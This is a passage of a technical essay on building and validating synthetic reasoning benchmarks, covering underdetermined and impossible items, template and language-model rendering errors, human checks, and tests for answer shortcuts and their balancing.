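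Language models seem to follow the same convention unless the prompt gives them the option to question it. In the main comparison by Jwa and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 91.7% on 264 CLUTRR questions. Its score was 44.7% when the prompt let it reply that the facts were insufficient or contradictory, and 89.0% when the prompt also included CLUTRR's kinship rules. Most likely, GPT-5 reported insufficient facts where the facts really did leave the relation open, and the scorer marked those replies wrong. Shared defaults can therefore make an underdetermined question usable, but the score then depends on both reasoning and following the defaults, so a more careful reader may score lower.

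### Hidden events

The same test applies to the abduction questions in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, which ask for an event missing from the story. The model has to reconstruct the states before and after the missing event and infer the event from the difference, so the question has exactly one answer only if no other event would produce the same change.

Suppose Karen owns and possesses the chess piece before the gap, and the hidden event involves Charity. These are the possible changes under the paper's rules:

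| Hidden event | Owner afterwards | Possessor afterwards | Other change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | Charity | Charity | None |
| Sale | Charity | Charity | None |
| Exchange | Charity | Charity | Karen gets another object |
| Loan | Karen | Charity | None |

The reader can recognise a loan because Karen is still the owner, and an exchange because a second object changes hands. But a gift and a sale have the same effect, because the state does not record money. Later events do not help the reader tell them apart either, because the rules permit or forbid an event based only on the current state.

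This ambiguity may lower scores, depending on how the scorer compares answers. The paper checks both the written reasoning and the final answer, using matching rules specific to each type of task. If those rules require the same kind of event, rather than any event with the same effect, a model that answers "gift" where the generator stored "sale" is wrongly marked as failing. Anyone who reuses the generator should test this by giving the scorer both answers.

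It matters because the scores on this task are very low. GPT-5.4 scored 83% on questions that follow events forwards and 27% on those about hidden events or facts, and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6 had almost the same results. The paper attributes the gap to weaker training in reasoning backwards. Confusion between gifts and sales could make the gap look larger than it is, but could not explain all of it. Even if every hidden event were equally likely to be a gift or a sale, a perfect reasoner who guessed between them would be right half the time. The paper also reports how often at least one of up to 128 attempts is correct. This measure would hide the problem, because a model that varied its guess would almost certainly match the stored event at least once.

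Some hidden events become recoverable if the generator adds another event after the gap. A breakage, for instance, changes neither the owner nor the possessor, so if the story goes on to describe only loans and sales, the reader cannot tell that the piece broke. If the piece was intact before the gap and the story ends with its repair, the missing event must be a breakage, because the rules allow people to repair only broken objects. The reader still cannot tell who broke the piece, so a question about that person would need another rule, for example that only the possessor can break an object.

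For gifts and sales, the builder has to make a different change, such as asking who received the piece, having the scorer accept both events, or adding to the story that Charity paid.

### Logic grids and impossible puzzles

In a logic grid puzzle, the reader uses clues to match people with features such as houses, pets or drinks. The answer is the whole grid, so exactly one arrangement must fit the clues. Suppose Ann, Bo and Cy live in a row of three houses, and Ann lives immediately to the left of Bo. From left to right, the order could be Ann-Bo-Cy or Cy-Ann-Bo. A second clue, that Cy does not live in the first house, leaves only Ann-Bo-Cy.

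A solver can check that a logic grid puzzle has exactly one solution without listing every grid. It finds one solution, adds a statement that rules out that solution, and searches again. If the second search finds no solution, the first is unique. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,000 such puzzles. Its generator samples a completed grid and produces many clues that are true of it, then removes clues for as long as exactly one solution remains. The largest puzzles have six houses and six kinds of feature, which allows 720⁶ grids, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷, before any clues. Some tasks in REASONING GYM and SynLogic, however, have items with more than one valid answer.

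A planning puzzle can have several solutions, because the scorer can check any plan the model proposes by executing it, but it must have at least one. The best-known failure to check this is in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles of increasing size. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size in each puzzle, and they took this as a limit on the models' ability to reason.

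In River Crossing, one of the four puzzles, several actors, each with their own agent, must cross a river with all the agents in a small boat. An actor may not be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-seat boat for the larger puzzles, but at most five pairs can cross in such a boat, so the puzzles with six or more pairs had no solution. A model would fail these puzzles whatever plan it gave, and even if it correctly replied that they were impossible.

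A simple search would have caught this. In a six-pair puzzle, each of the 12 people and the boat can be on either bank, so there are at most 2¹³ = 8,192 arrangements. A program can start from the first arrangement, follow every permitted crossing, and check whether it reaches the goal.

Lawsen (2025) pointed out the impossible puzzles in a short comment, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. The comment also objected to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 32,767 for 15 disks. At ten tokens (the units of text that models write) per move, listing them all would take over 300,000 tokens, far more than the limit of 64,000 in Apple's tests. Models did well when Lawsen instead asked them for a short program that would print the moves. Lawsen later said the comment began as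 a joke and contained mistakes, but its objection about the boat is mathematically correct.

The two objections explain only part of the original results. Three pairs can cross in 11 trips with a two-seat boat, but Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong after about four. The same model also failed with ten disks, although the 1,023 moves required fit easily within the token limit. Pro and Dantas (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, accepted Lawsen's criticism of the test but argued that writing a program for the puzzle requires a different skill from carrying out a long series of moves without error.

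Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. On the Tower of Hanoi, they let models give their solutions a few moves at a time, so output length was much less of a constraint, but the models still failed at around eight disks. On River Crossing, they used only solvable puzzles, and the models solved some with more than 100 pairs.

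That last result is less impressive than it sounds. Puzzles with more than five pairs need a boat with at least four seats, and four seats make an easy routine possible. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and they repeat this until everyone is across. Every actor stays with their own agent, so the rule about actors and agents is never broken. A puzzle with 100 pairs therefore takes 197 crossings but hardly any search, whereas three pairs in a two-seat boat need careful planning. The replication confirms that the zeros on the impossible puzzles had nothing to do with reasoning, but the failures on the small puzzles still count.

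### What to do with a faulty item

A builder who finds a contradictory story should discard it or correct the generator, because no scoring rule can fix the contradiction. The builder has more options when a question is underdetermined.

The simplest remedy is to reject questions that fail the check and generate others. This takes little computing time, but it can change what the benchmark tests, because some kinds of question fail far more often than others. In an extreme example, all 330 questions in Jwa and colleagues' strict set of CLUTRR questions have only two facts, so rejecting everything else would remove the long chains that made the benchmark difficult. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, answered all 330 correctly. A builder should therefore compare the questions before and after rejection, and generate more of any kind that has become rare.

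The builder can keep the item by adding a fact, as in the repair to Ana's family. The builder then has to run both solver calls again, because the new fact may contradict the story, and remeasure the reasoning depth, because the fact may allow a shorter route to the answer. Adding a rule to the prompt requires the same checks. CLUTRR could tell the reader to treat a child's grandparent as the person's own parent, but the item would then test whether a model can apply an artificial rule rather than whether it understands families.

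The builder can also keep the story as it is and make "cannot be determined" the gold answer. In a simple version from bAbI, a person may be in either of two places, and the correct answer to a question about one of them is "maybe". Such items test whether a model can detect missing information. When Jwa and colleagues deleted a necessary fact from the strict CLUTRR questions, two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and EXAONE-3.5-7.8B, still gave a family relation for 68% and 64% of them respectively, even though the prompt allowed them to reply that the facts were insufficient. The three largest open models in the study usually declined to answer. To make this fair, the prompt has to offer that reply on every item, including those with a determined answer, and state the background rules. Otherwise the builder will mark careful answers wrong, as probably happened with GPT-5.

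The builder can also accept more than one answer, but a question can have several answers for two different reasons. In one bAbI item, Bill gives Mary a football and later an apple, and the question is what Bill gave to Mary. The stored answer is "football", but Yang and colleagues' method answered "apple", which is equally true. Both answers hold in the same world, so the complete answer lists both objects. Carl, by contrast, is either Ana's father or her father-in-law. A response that listed both as facts would be wrong in every world, and the right response is that he must be one or the other.

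*PhantomWiki* (2025), by Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, is designed for questions like the one about Bill. Its generator creates a fictional population with families, friends, jobs and hobbies, and writes an encyclopedia article about each person. A question such as "Who is the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching?" may have several correct answers, and a logic program finds them all. The scorer compares the model's list with the complete one using F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the model found. If the complete list has three names and a model gives two of them plus a wrong one, both shares are two thirds, and so is the F1 score.

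A more lenient scoring rule can reward guessing. Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues let a method give several family relations for a CLUTRR question and counted the response as correct if any of them matched the stored answer. Under that rule, a method could get full marks by naming every possible relation. Their own method didn't do this, but it did work out a separate answer from each path it found between two people. On the 175 stories with two paths, it scored 73% when it used both and 63% when it used only the shortest. The improvement may come partly from better reasoning and partly from having a second chance to match.

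## Turning the symbolic facts into a story

The solver works on symbols, but the model being tested reads sentences. The renderer has to put every fact the answer needs into words without adding anything that changes the answer. Builders use fixed templates, paraphrases by human writers, or prose from a language model. Each method could render two events from the story about Mira, `go(Mira, office)` and `drop(Mira, lamp)`, as follows:

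| Method | Text |
|---|---|
| Fixed templates | Mira went to the office. Mira put down the lamp. |
| Human paraphrase | Mira carried the lamp to the office and left it there. |
| Language model | In the office, Mira cleared a corner of the desk for the lamp, then wondered if it would look better elsewhere. |

The last version reads most like a real story, but it omits the second event. Mira may still be holding the lamp when she goes to the hallway, so the lamp could be in either room.

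### Fixed templates

A template is a sentence with slots, such as "[person] went to the [place]". The renderer looks up the template for each fact and fills in the names. The main advantage of templates is that the builder has to check each one only once. If 20 templates mean what they should, and the program fills the slots correctly, every sentence in a million stories will be right.

*QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares logic benchmarks by whether their text is sure to match the logic. It credits RuleTaker, ProofWriter and two other template-based benchmarks with this, but not FOLIO, which people wrote by hand, or ProverQA, whose text came from a language model.

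The drawback is monotony. A model that handles one wording of each fact may not handle the many wordings people use. Repeated patterns can also provide clues to the answer, a problem the next section discusses.

### Paraphrases by human writers

For CLUTRR, Sinha and colleagues gave crowd workers one to three family facts and asked for a short story that mentioned all of them. The workers also saw the relation that the facts implied, but were told to leave it out. Other workers then reviewed the stories, and the benchmark uses only the 79% that passed.

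The collection has 6,016 paraphrases, about 19 for each possible combination of facts. Its vocabulary is about 3,800 words, compared with 150 in bAbI. To measure variety, Sinha and colleagues compared paraphrases of the same facts, dividing the number of words two paraphrases shared by the number of different words across the two. The average was 0.20 for single words and 0.04 for pairs of neighbouring words, so workers given the same facts wrote very different sentences.

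Collecting enough paraphrases for longer stories would have been impractical because the number of possible combinations grows quickly with length. Sinha and colleagues instead replaced the names in the short paraphrases with slots and joined the pieces. In one example, Frank goes to the park with his father, Brett, and phones his brother, Boyd. In the next piece, Boyd goes to a baseball game with his son, Jim. Together the pieces imply that Jim is Brett's grandson, although the phone call has nothing to do with the game. The sentence "He wanted to go out for some beers" appears between them, and "he" could be either brother. This doesn't affect the answer here, but an unclear pronoun could change it if the sentence also stated a family relation.

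Reusing sentences also repeats any mistakes in them. StepGame (Shi, Zhang and Lipani, 2022) is a benchmark of questions about where one object is in relation to another. It extends bAbI's spatial questions to eight directions and up to ten steps, as *Reframing Spatial Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (2024) describes. Crowd workers wrote its template sentences, each of which expresses one fact.

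Li, Hogg and Cohn (2024), in *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models*, checked all 214 templates and found 14 that did not express the intended relation. These are four of them, with X and Y for the two objects:

| Intended relation | Sentence | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| X is to the right of Y | "Y and X are parallel, and Y is to the right of X" | The objects are the wrong way round |
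| X is to the upper right of Y | "Object A is above object X and to the right of it, too" | Y is missing, and "A" is a fixed letter |
| X is to the upper left of Y | "X is diagonally left and above X" | X appears twice and Y is missing |
| X is to the lower right of Y | "X is to the right and above Y", at about 45 degrees | The sentence describes the upper right |

Li and colleagues corrected most of the faults but had to remove the sentences made from four templates. Two of these templates were missing an object. The other two were used for several relations, so readers could not tell which relation a sentence described.

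Fourteen of the 214 templates were faulty, and the longer a story is, the more likely it is to use at least one of them. Among StepGame items without distractors, 7.6% of one-step items contained a faulty sentence. If each sentence in a ten-step story carries the same risk, about 55% of those stories should contain at least one fault (1 − 0.924¹⁰). Li and colleagues counted 54%. With distractors, which add more sentences, the figure was 74%. Such faults distort the relationship between difficulty and score, because the longest items are also the most likely to be wrong.

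A faulty sentence does not make the gold answer wrong if the sentence is a distractor or the error is too small to change the answer. For example, if an object is five places to the right, reversing one step still leaves it three places to the right, which is the same direction. Yang and colleagues examined the first 100 items of each length in the version with distractors and found wrong gold answers in 107 of the 1,000.

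A model can still learn the errors. On one-step questions, a model trained on StepGame's examples scored 98.6%, while Yang and colleagues' combination of GPT-3 and a logic solver scored 92.6%. They attribute the gap to the trained model having learned mistakes that also appear in the test. Reading 214 sentences before release would have prevented these errors.

### Prose from a language model

MuSR's murder mysteries are much closer to ordinary fiction, and the method is designed to limit how far GPT-4 can stray from the facts. Sprague and colleagues start with the central facts, such as a suspect having had an opportunity to commit the murder. GPT-4 then expands each fact into a small tree of clues. For example, it might support the opportunity with the fact that the suspect had a key to the victim's study and a piece of common sense that the story leaves unstated.

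Simple checks called validators reject unsuitable clues. One bans the word "motive" from the clues, so the reader has to work out the motive. If GPT-4 fails three times to expand a part of the tree, the program leaves that part as it is.

Sprague and colleagues found that GPT-4 dropped facts if it had to write the whole story at once. They therefore divide the clues by suspect, ask for one chapter about each, and join the chapters. To measure the effect, they had GPT-4 check how many of the intended clues each story supported, using 25 stories for each version of the method. The last column shows how often GPT-4 then solved the mysteries:

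| Version | Average length in words | Clues present | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole story at once, no validators | 428 | 67% | 60% |
| Chapters, no validators | 924 | 93% | 60% |
| Chapters and validators | 900 | 95% | 84% |

Chapters restored most of the missing clues but did not make the mysteries easier to solve. Some of the stories probably had faults in the clues themselves, which the validators then removed. Chapters did not increase the share of facts present in another part of MuSR, where people move objects and readers have to work out where someone would look for them. Those stories contained 83% of the facts without chapters and 82% with them.

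A single missing clue can spoil a mystery. The murderer has means, motive and opportunity, while the innocent suspect has only two of these and a suspicious detail that proves nothing. If the story omits the murderer's motive, each suspect has two of the three. An added detail can also spoil the mystery. Suppose the innocent suspect has no motive, but GPT-4 mentions in passing that the victim had ruined this person's business. Both suspects now have means, motive and opportunity, but a check for missing clues would find nothing wrong.

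Sprague and colleagues' test with human readers could catch both kinds of fault. Three people answered each of 34 murder mysteries, and the majority answer matched the gold answer on 32. The majority answer also matched on 38 of 40 stories about moved objects and on all 34 stories about assigning people to tasks. Four of the seven readers had co-written the paper, but the most accurate reader was a student who did not know how the stories had been made.

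*Explore Theory of Mind* (2024) takes a more cautious approach to stories about what people know and believe. A program tracks the events and each person's beliefs, and writes the questions and answers without a language model, which protects the gold answers from a model's mistakes. Turning the plain story into fuller prose is an optional last step. The fuller version can still change the story so that it no longer matches the gold answers, but the builder can keep the plain version and check the fuller one against it.

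### Easier tests from language models

A test written by a language model can be valid but less demanding than one written by people. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović examined this in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025), using two reading benchmarks based on Wikipedia passages. Questions in DROP require counting, arithmetic or comparison, while those in CondaQA test what follows from a negated statement. Crowd workers wrote the original questions. Gill and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write new ones about the same kind of passage, along with small edits to test whether a model could still answer after a specific change.

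Gill and colleagues needed several rounds of work to get valid questions. The instructions written for the original crowd workers produced poor results, so they wrote new prompts, generated several questions at a time and filtered them with further calls to the model. One of the three researchers then judged 89% of 100 DROP questions and 73% of 114 CondaQA questions to be valid. When 16 language-processing researchers compared the model's work with the originals, they usually preferred the model's, mainly because it followed the guidelines more closely. However, they more often preferred the human version for a type of DROP edit that adds a reasoning step.

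Gill and colleagues then tested five models on valid items from both sources, after removing generated questions on which human readers could not agree. DROP scores measure the overlap between the words in the model's answer and those in the stored answer, while CondaQA scores are the percentage correct:

| Model | DROP, human | DROP, generated | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
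| GPT-4 Turbo | 59.3 | 81.8 | 76.7 | 79.7 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 84.8 | 69.8 | 84.1 |
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 90.9 | 72.4 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.5 | 74.6 | 81.0 | 81.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 | 76.3 |

Every model scored higher on the generated questions than on the human-written ones, by at least 16 points on DROP. The models ranked in the same order on DROP, but the order changed on CondaQA, where GPT-4o went from last to first. Some of that change may be chance, since several models had close scores. Llama was an exception on a stricter measure, which required a correct answer to the same question about all four versions of a passage. It scored lower on the generated material (36%) than on the human-written material (51%).

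These results do not apply directly to a benchmark like MuSR. GPT-4 Turbo chose the questions as well as their wording, whereas in MuSR a program fixes the central facts and the answer. But a language model that only writes the prose could make the clues more obvious than a person would. Builders can test for this by turning the same hidden worlds into stories in two ways and comparing the scores.

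### What the wording does to the score

Sinha and colleagues made such a comparison when they introduced CLUTRR. They trained several text models on the stories, and a graph network that received the family relations directly. On stories without distractors, the graph network scored 100% and the best text model scored 67%. The test stories used paraphrases that the models had not seen in training. When Sinha and colleagues used the same paraphrases for training and testing, the text models came close to the graph network. But they had also cut the number of paraphrases to a fifth, which may explain some of the improvement.

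A second experiment kept the facts the same and replaced the paraphrases with simple templates like bAbI's. These are average scores over 12 combinations of training and test stories, all with distractors in training:

| Model | Human paraphrases | Simple templates |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| Relation Network | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| MAC | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| BERT | 0.23 | 0.58 |
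| BERT with an added LSTM | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Graph network | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The family relations and the answers were the same in both columns, so the text models' gains must come from easier reading. This comparison is better evidence than the gap between the text models and the graph network, which differ in design as well as input. The graph network had no text to misread, but after training on stories without distractors, it scored only 0.24 when the test stories included detours through other relatives, which is a failure of inference.

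These results are from 2019, for small networks trained on several thousand stories. Later models often had the opposite weakness, in that they read the sentences well but could not combine them reliably. Li and colleagues tested GPT-3 on the corrected StepGame, and it misread only two of 200 templates. When GPT-3 turned the sentences into facts and a logic solver worked out the answers, the combination got 998 of 1,000 questions right. On its own, GPT-3 scored 77% on one-step questions and 22% on ten-step questions.

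Anyone testing a current model can separate the two skills in the same way, by giving it the story in one run and a plain list of the facts in another. If the model does well only with the list, it has trouble reading the story. If it fails with both, rewriting the story more clearly will not help.

Even the subject matter can affect the score. Zheng and colleagues had a language model turn the same logical structures into texts about food, animals, universities or mathematics, and found that the accuracy of the models they tested varied with the topic.

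The question needs careful wording too. ToMi is a generated benchmark in which people move objects between containers, and the model has to say where an object is or where someone believes it is. In *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?* (2025), Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues checked 100 of its stories, with 600 questions, and found that many questions did not make clear how exact the answer should be. If an apple is in a box in the kitchen and the question asks where the apple is, both "the box" and "the kitchen" are true, but only "the box" counts as correct. About 30% of the responses that the scorer marked wrong named the room instead of the container. Asking "Which container is the apple in?" would remove the ambiguity.

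Mousavi and colleagues also found 50 questions with wrong gold answers. After they corrected the data and accepted valid but less exact answers, GPT-4's score rose from 70% to 85% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 68% to 81%. They made these changes together, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the wording.

### Checking the story against the hidden world

The most direct way to check a renderer is to run it in reverse:

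1. Parse the finished story back into symbolic facts, using a program or language model that has not seen the originals.
2. Compare the recovered facts with the ones the renderer received, and list any that are missing, new or different.
3. Run the solver on the recovered facts alone, including the test for a single answer, and compare the result with the gold answer.
4. Have people read a sample of the stories, including some that passed the first three steps.

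The ambiguous CLUTRR sentence that Yang and colleagues found, "A has grandsons B and C", shows how this works. In a full item, it could appear like this:

> Otto has two grandsons, Hugo and Felix. Felix took his daughter Nora to the zoo. How is Nora related to Hugo?

| | Given to the renderer | Recovered from the story |
|---|---|---|
| Hugo and Felix | Brothers | Both grandsons of Otto |
| Felix and Nora | Father and daughter | Father and daughter |
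| Nora's relation to Hugo | Niece | Niece, or a cousin's daughter |

The comparison in step 2 shows that the story doesn't say Hugo and Felix are brothers. Step 3 shows that this omission matters, because they could be cousins. Changing the first sentence to "Otto has two grandsons, the brothers Hugo and Felix" fixes the item.

Some builders use only part of this procedure. In QMFOL, Zheng and colleagues use a language model to translate each finished text back into logic and a theorem prover to determine whether the conclusion is true, false or unknown. If the result differs from the stored label, the program writes the text again. This catches a missing rule that the proof needs, because the conclusion would no longer follow, but it cannot catch a missing distractor, which they define as a rule that never changes the label. An item meant to have 20 distractors could therefore pass with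 15 and be easier than its difficulty setting suggests. Comparing the facts one by one would reveal the missing distractors.

Repeated attempts may also favour texts that a language model can translate easily. A builder who keeps the rejected versions can check whether they were wrong or just harder to read.

The parser also makes mistakes, and how many depends on the text. On StepGame, Yang and colleagues' method, which used GPT-3 as the parser, disagreed with the stored answer 108 times, but GPT-3 caused only one of those disagreements. On CLUTRR, where the sentences are more varied, it caused more than half. Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, misread 119 of the 200 StepGame templates in Li and colleagues' test. A builder should therefore try the parser on sentences with known meanings first. Yang and colleagues also found that GPT-3 usually parsed sentences better one at a time, if each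 made sense on its own.

A parser can also hide errors in a story. If the story wrongly says "grandsons", a language model might still return "brothers" because that is the more familiar situation. This is probably more likely when the same model writes and parses the story, since it may make the same wrong assumption both times. Using different models reduces the risk, but they may still make some of the same errors, so people need to read some of the stories as well.

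People checking the stories should read more than a handful. In one round of prompt testing, Gill and colleagues judged all 16 of the DROP questions they sampled to be valid, but when they checked 100, only 89% were. If 89% of questions are valid, a sample of 16 will contain no faults about one time in seven. Even 60 stories without a fault would only suggest that the true fault rate is probably below 5%. With templates, people can read every sentence pattern instead of a sample of stories, and correcting one pattern fixes every story that uses it.

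## Testing for shortcuts and template artefacts

A story can match its hidden world exactly and still let a model find the answer without following the facts. For example, if the lamp is always in the last room the story mentions, a model only has to read the final sentence. None of the earlier checks would reveal this, because they test whether the gold answer is right, which it is in these stories.

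### What makes a feature a shortcut

A feature, written `f`, is anything about an item that a program can measure, such as the number of sentences or the last room in the story. It is a shortcut if it meets two conditions. It has to predict the answer, which means that for some value `v` of the feature and some answer `a`,

`P(answer = a | f = v) ≠ P(answer = a)`

A feature of the items is a shortcut if it meets two conditions. First, an answer is more or less common among items with a particular value of the feature than among all items. Second, a model can detect the feature without doing the reasoning that the item should require.

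Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions like "Is the lamp in the office?", with these invented figures:

| Last room in the story | Answer "yes" | Answer "no" | Share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The room in the question | 72 | 28 | 72% |
| Another room | 28 | 72 | 28% |
| All items | 100 | 100 | 50% |

Always giving the same answer would score 50%. Answering "yes" only when the last room matched the one in the question would score 72% (144 of 200). This is unlikely to be due to chance, since random guessing would score between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time. The room where Mira puts down the lamp predicts the answer even better, but it is not a shortcut, because a model has to follow the events to find it.

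A feature can meet the definition without improving a guesser's score. If the answer is "true" for 90% of long stories and 70% of short ones, the best guess is "true" either way. The feature may still help in combination with others, so builders should compare how often each answer occurs with different values of the feature, as well as comparing scores.

### A battery of simple tests

To look for shortcuts, a builder can write programs that use only part of each item and measure how often they guess the gold answer. These seven tests cover the most common patterns:

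| Test | What the program uses | A likely cause of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | The most common gold answer | The generator draws some answers more often than others |
| Answer position | The place of the correct option in the list | The generator adds the correct option first and does not shuffle |
| Question only | The question without the story | Certain names or objects go with certain answers |
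| Story only | The story without the question | The generator builds the whole story around one planted answer |
| Bag of words | The number of times each word occurs, in any order | Some templates appear mostly with one answer |
| Last-mentioned entity | The last person, place or object of the right type | The story tends to end with the decisive event |
| Story length | The number of words or sentences | Items with the answer "true" contain a full proof and the others do not |

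The tests for the majority answer, answer position and last-mentioned entity need only a fixed rule. For the other tests, the builder trains a small classifier on some of the items and tests it on the rest. A rule or classifier reveals a further shortcut only if it scores higher than always giving the majority answer, not just higher than random guessing. The builder should also run the tests separately for each difficulty level and question type, because a strong pattern in one group can disappear in the average. The generator can produce as many items as the tests need. With 10,000 items, chance moves a score of 50% by only about one percentage point in either direction.

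Researchers began running such tests on generated benchmarks in the years after bAbI. The results are mainly of historical interest, because the models were small networks trained on each dataset. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained models on bAbI stories without the questions. These models scored above 50% on 14 of the 20 tasks and sometimes matched a model given both story and question. A score of 50% is no better than guessing on a yes-or-no task, but it is high for a question with six possible rooms. When a story follows only one object, the question is probably easy to guess. Kaushik and Lipton also found a shortcut in human-written text. On the Children's Book Test, which gives 20 sentences of context, models were about as accurate with only the last sentence as with all 20.

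Stories about false beliefs had a related weakness. *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (2018) introduced generated stories modelled on psychological experiments with children. In the best-known one, Sally puts a toy in one place and leaves, Anne moves it, and children have to say where Sally will look for it. The neural networks in the study failed these tasks, and did notably worse when the test stories contained random extra sentences.

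A year later, in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* (2019), Le, Boureau and Nickel showed that a model could solve the existing tasks without tracking beliefs, by exploiting regularities in the data. If the toy always moves while Sally is away, the right answer is always where she left it. They responded with ToMi, whose ambiguous questions were discussed in the previous section. Its generator tracks every character's beliefs and rejects stories until it has equal numbers of three types: stories where a character's belief is true, where it is false, and where one character is wrong about another's belief. Methods that had succeeded on the earlier benchmarks failed on ToMi.

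### Shortcuts that follow from logic

Balancing works well when the builder knows which pattern to remove. Zhang, Li and colleagues argue that some benchmarks have too many patterns to balance. Their rule theories about Alice belong to a set of problems they call SimpleLogic. Each problem has at least one fact and 5 to 30 properties, drawn from a list of 150 adjectives. It has up to four times as many rules as properties, and each rule has one to three conditions. A proof takes at most six steps. Every sentence follows a fixed template and the adjectives' meanings are irrelevant, so neither wording nor general knowledge can help solve the problems.

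BERT is capable of solving these problems. Zhang and colleagues set its internal weights by hand so that each layer carried out one step of forward chaining, and this version solved every problem with a proof of up to ten steps. But when they trained BERT on examples from one sampler, it often failed on items from the other, as the section on generating worlds described. RP, or Rule-Priority, samples the rules first, and LP, or Label-Priority, samples the answers first. LP* is a variant of LP that tends to allow more alternative proofs of the same property. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by reasoning depth:

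| Training items | Test items | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP | RP | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| RP | LP | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| RP and LP | RP and LP | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| RP and LP | LP* | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

Training BERT on data from both samplers fixed the failure on LP, but accuracy fell close to chance on the deepest LP* items. A builder who tested only shallow items, or only items from the training sampler, would have concluded that BERT had learned to reason.

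BERT used the number of rules, among other features. Extra rules can only add proofs, so theories with more rules tend to prove more. This affects any sampler that does not deliberately counteract it. The same argument applies to the number of facts. This argument would not hold for rules with exceptions, where a new fact can overturn a conclusion. The length of the rules also matters, because a rule with three conditions is less likely to apply than a rule with one.

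To remove the link between the number of rules and the answer, Zhang and colleagues discarded items until "true" and "false" were equally common at each number of rules. Balancing the answers alone would have left 6,822 items with 38 rules but only 339 with 80, so they also kept the original spread of rule counts. They had to generate 5.6 million items, ten times as many as they needed, even though they balanced only the problems with up to 80 rules. Balancing those with up to 110 rules would have taken over 100 times as many.

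BERT had relied on the feature. When the test items were balanced, the accuracy of the version trained on ordinary RP items fell from 95.5% to 88.3% at depth 6. Training on balanced items raised accuracy on the deepest LP items from 57.3% to 68.1%, so removing one shortcut helped but left most of the errors.

Removing several features together quickly becomes expensive. If the rarer answer has a share `p` among items with certain features, a balanced sample can keep all of those items and an equal number of the others. That is a fraction `2p` of the total, so the generator has to produce `1/(2p)` times as many items. Zhang and colleagues calculated this for one combination of features:

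| Features of the item | Share of "true" | Items to generate for each one kept |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 |
| 15 facts and an average of 2.65 to 2.75 properties per statement | 97.5% | 20.0 |
| The same, with 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 |

Other combinations of features may be worse, and nobody can list every feature in advance. This is a serious problem for training a model to reason. Building a benchmark is easier, because a shortcut can remain if its effect is known. If a guesser that uses rule counts, fact counts and rule lengths scores 75%, a model's score of 76% is very little evidence that it can reason.

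### What remains after balancing

A builder can create a near-copy of each item with the opposite answer instead of discarding items. Vompa and Tammet (2026) did this with the same kinds of logic problem in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*. To make a provable property unprovable in an RP item, their program removes rules or facts until the proof fails. It usually replaces each removed rule with one that has the same conclusion but conditions the facts don't satisfy. To make an unprovable property provable, it adds a rule that completes a proof and removes another rule with the same conclusion. The numbers of rules and facts therefore change very little.

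They measured the correlation between each feature and the answer, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means that the feature has no straight-line relationship with the answer. These are some of the results for RP items:

| Feature | Original items | Altered copies | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.277 | −0.247 | 0.019 |
| Number of times the property in question appears | 0.431 | −0.298 | 0.078 |
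| Number of rules that conclude this property | 0.486 | −0.270 | 0.131 |
| Ratio of rules to facts | −0.139 | −0.024 | −0.100 |

The number of rules that conclude the property in question and the ratio of rules to facts both still had some predictive value after balancing. The 0.019 for the number of rules is small because two opposite patterns cancel out. A higher number of rules predicts "true" in the original items and "false" in the altered copies. Vompa and Tammet warn that a model able to tell the two groups apart could apply the right pattern to each.

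Balancing had very different effects on models that answered directly and models that wrote out their steps. These are the scores of small models trained on RP items, without the other improvements that the paper tests:

| Training | Tested on RP | Tested on LP |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers, original items | 87.9% | 56.8% |
| Direct answers, with altered copies | 55.7% | 58.2% |
| Written steps, original items | 95.4% | 81.1% |
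| Written steps, with altered copies | 99.1% | 94.5% |

The model that answered directly lost almost all its apparent ability once the shortcuts stopped working, which suggests it had learned little else. Training on altered copies can therefore stop a model from using shortcuts without teaching it a better method. The model that wrote out its steps, however, improved on both tests.

Vompa and Tammet also found a shortcut that earlier balancing had not removed. Zhang and colleagues had balanced reasoning depth, but for unprovable properties they measured it backwards from the question. Most of the unprovable items were shallow when measured forwards from the facts, so a model could guess the answer from the length of the inference chains. A builder who balances one measure of difficulty should check the others afterwards.

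### Habits that a general model brings

BERT could learn from hundreds of thousands of examples that the answer is usually "true" when there are 80 rules. A general language model that has never seen the generator's output could not have learned this, but it can still use habits from its earlier training, such as answering with the last place mentioned in the story. Detecting those habits requires different checks.

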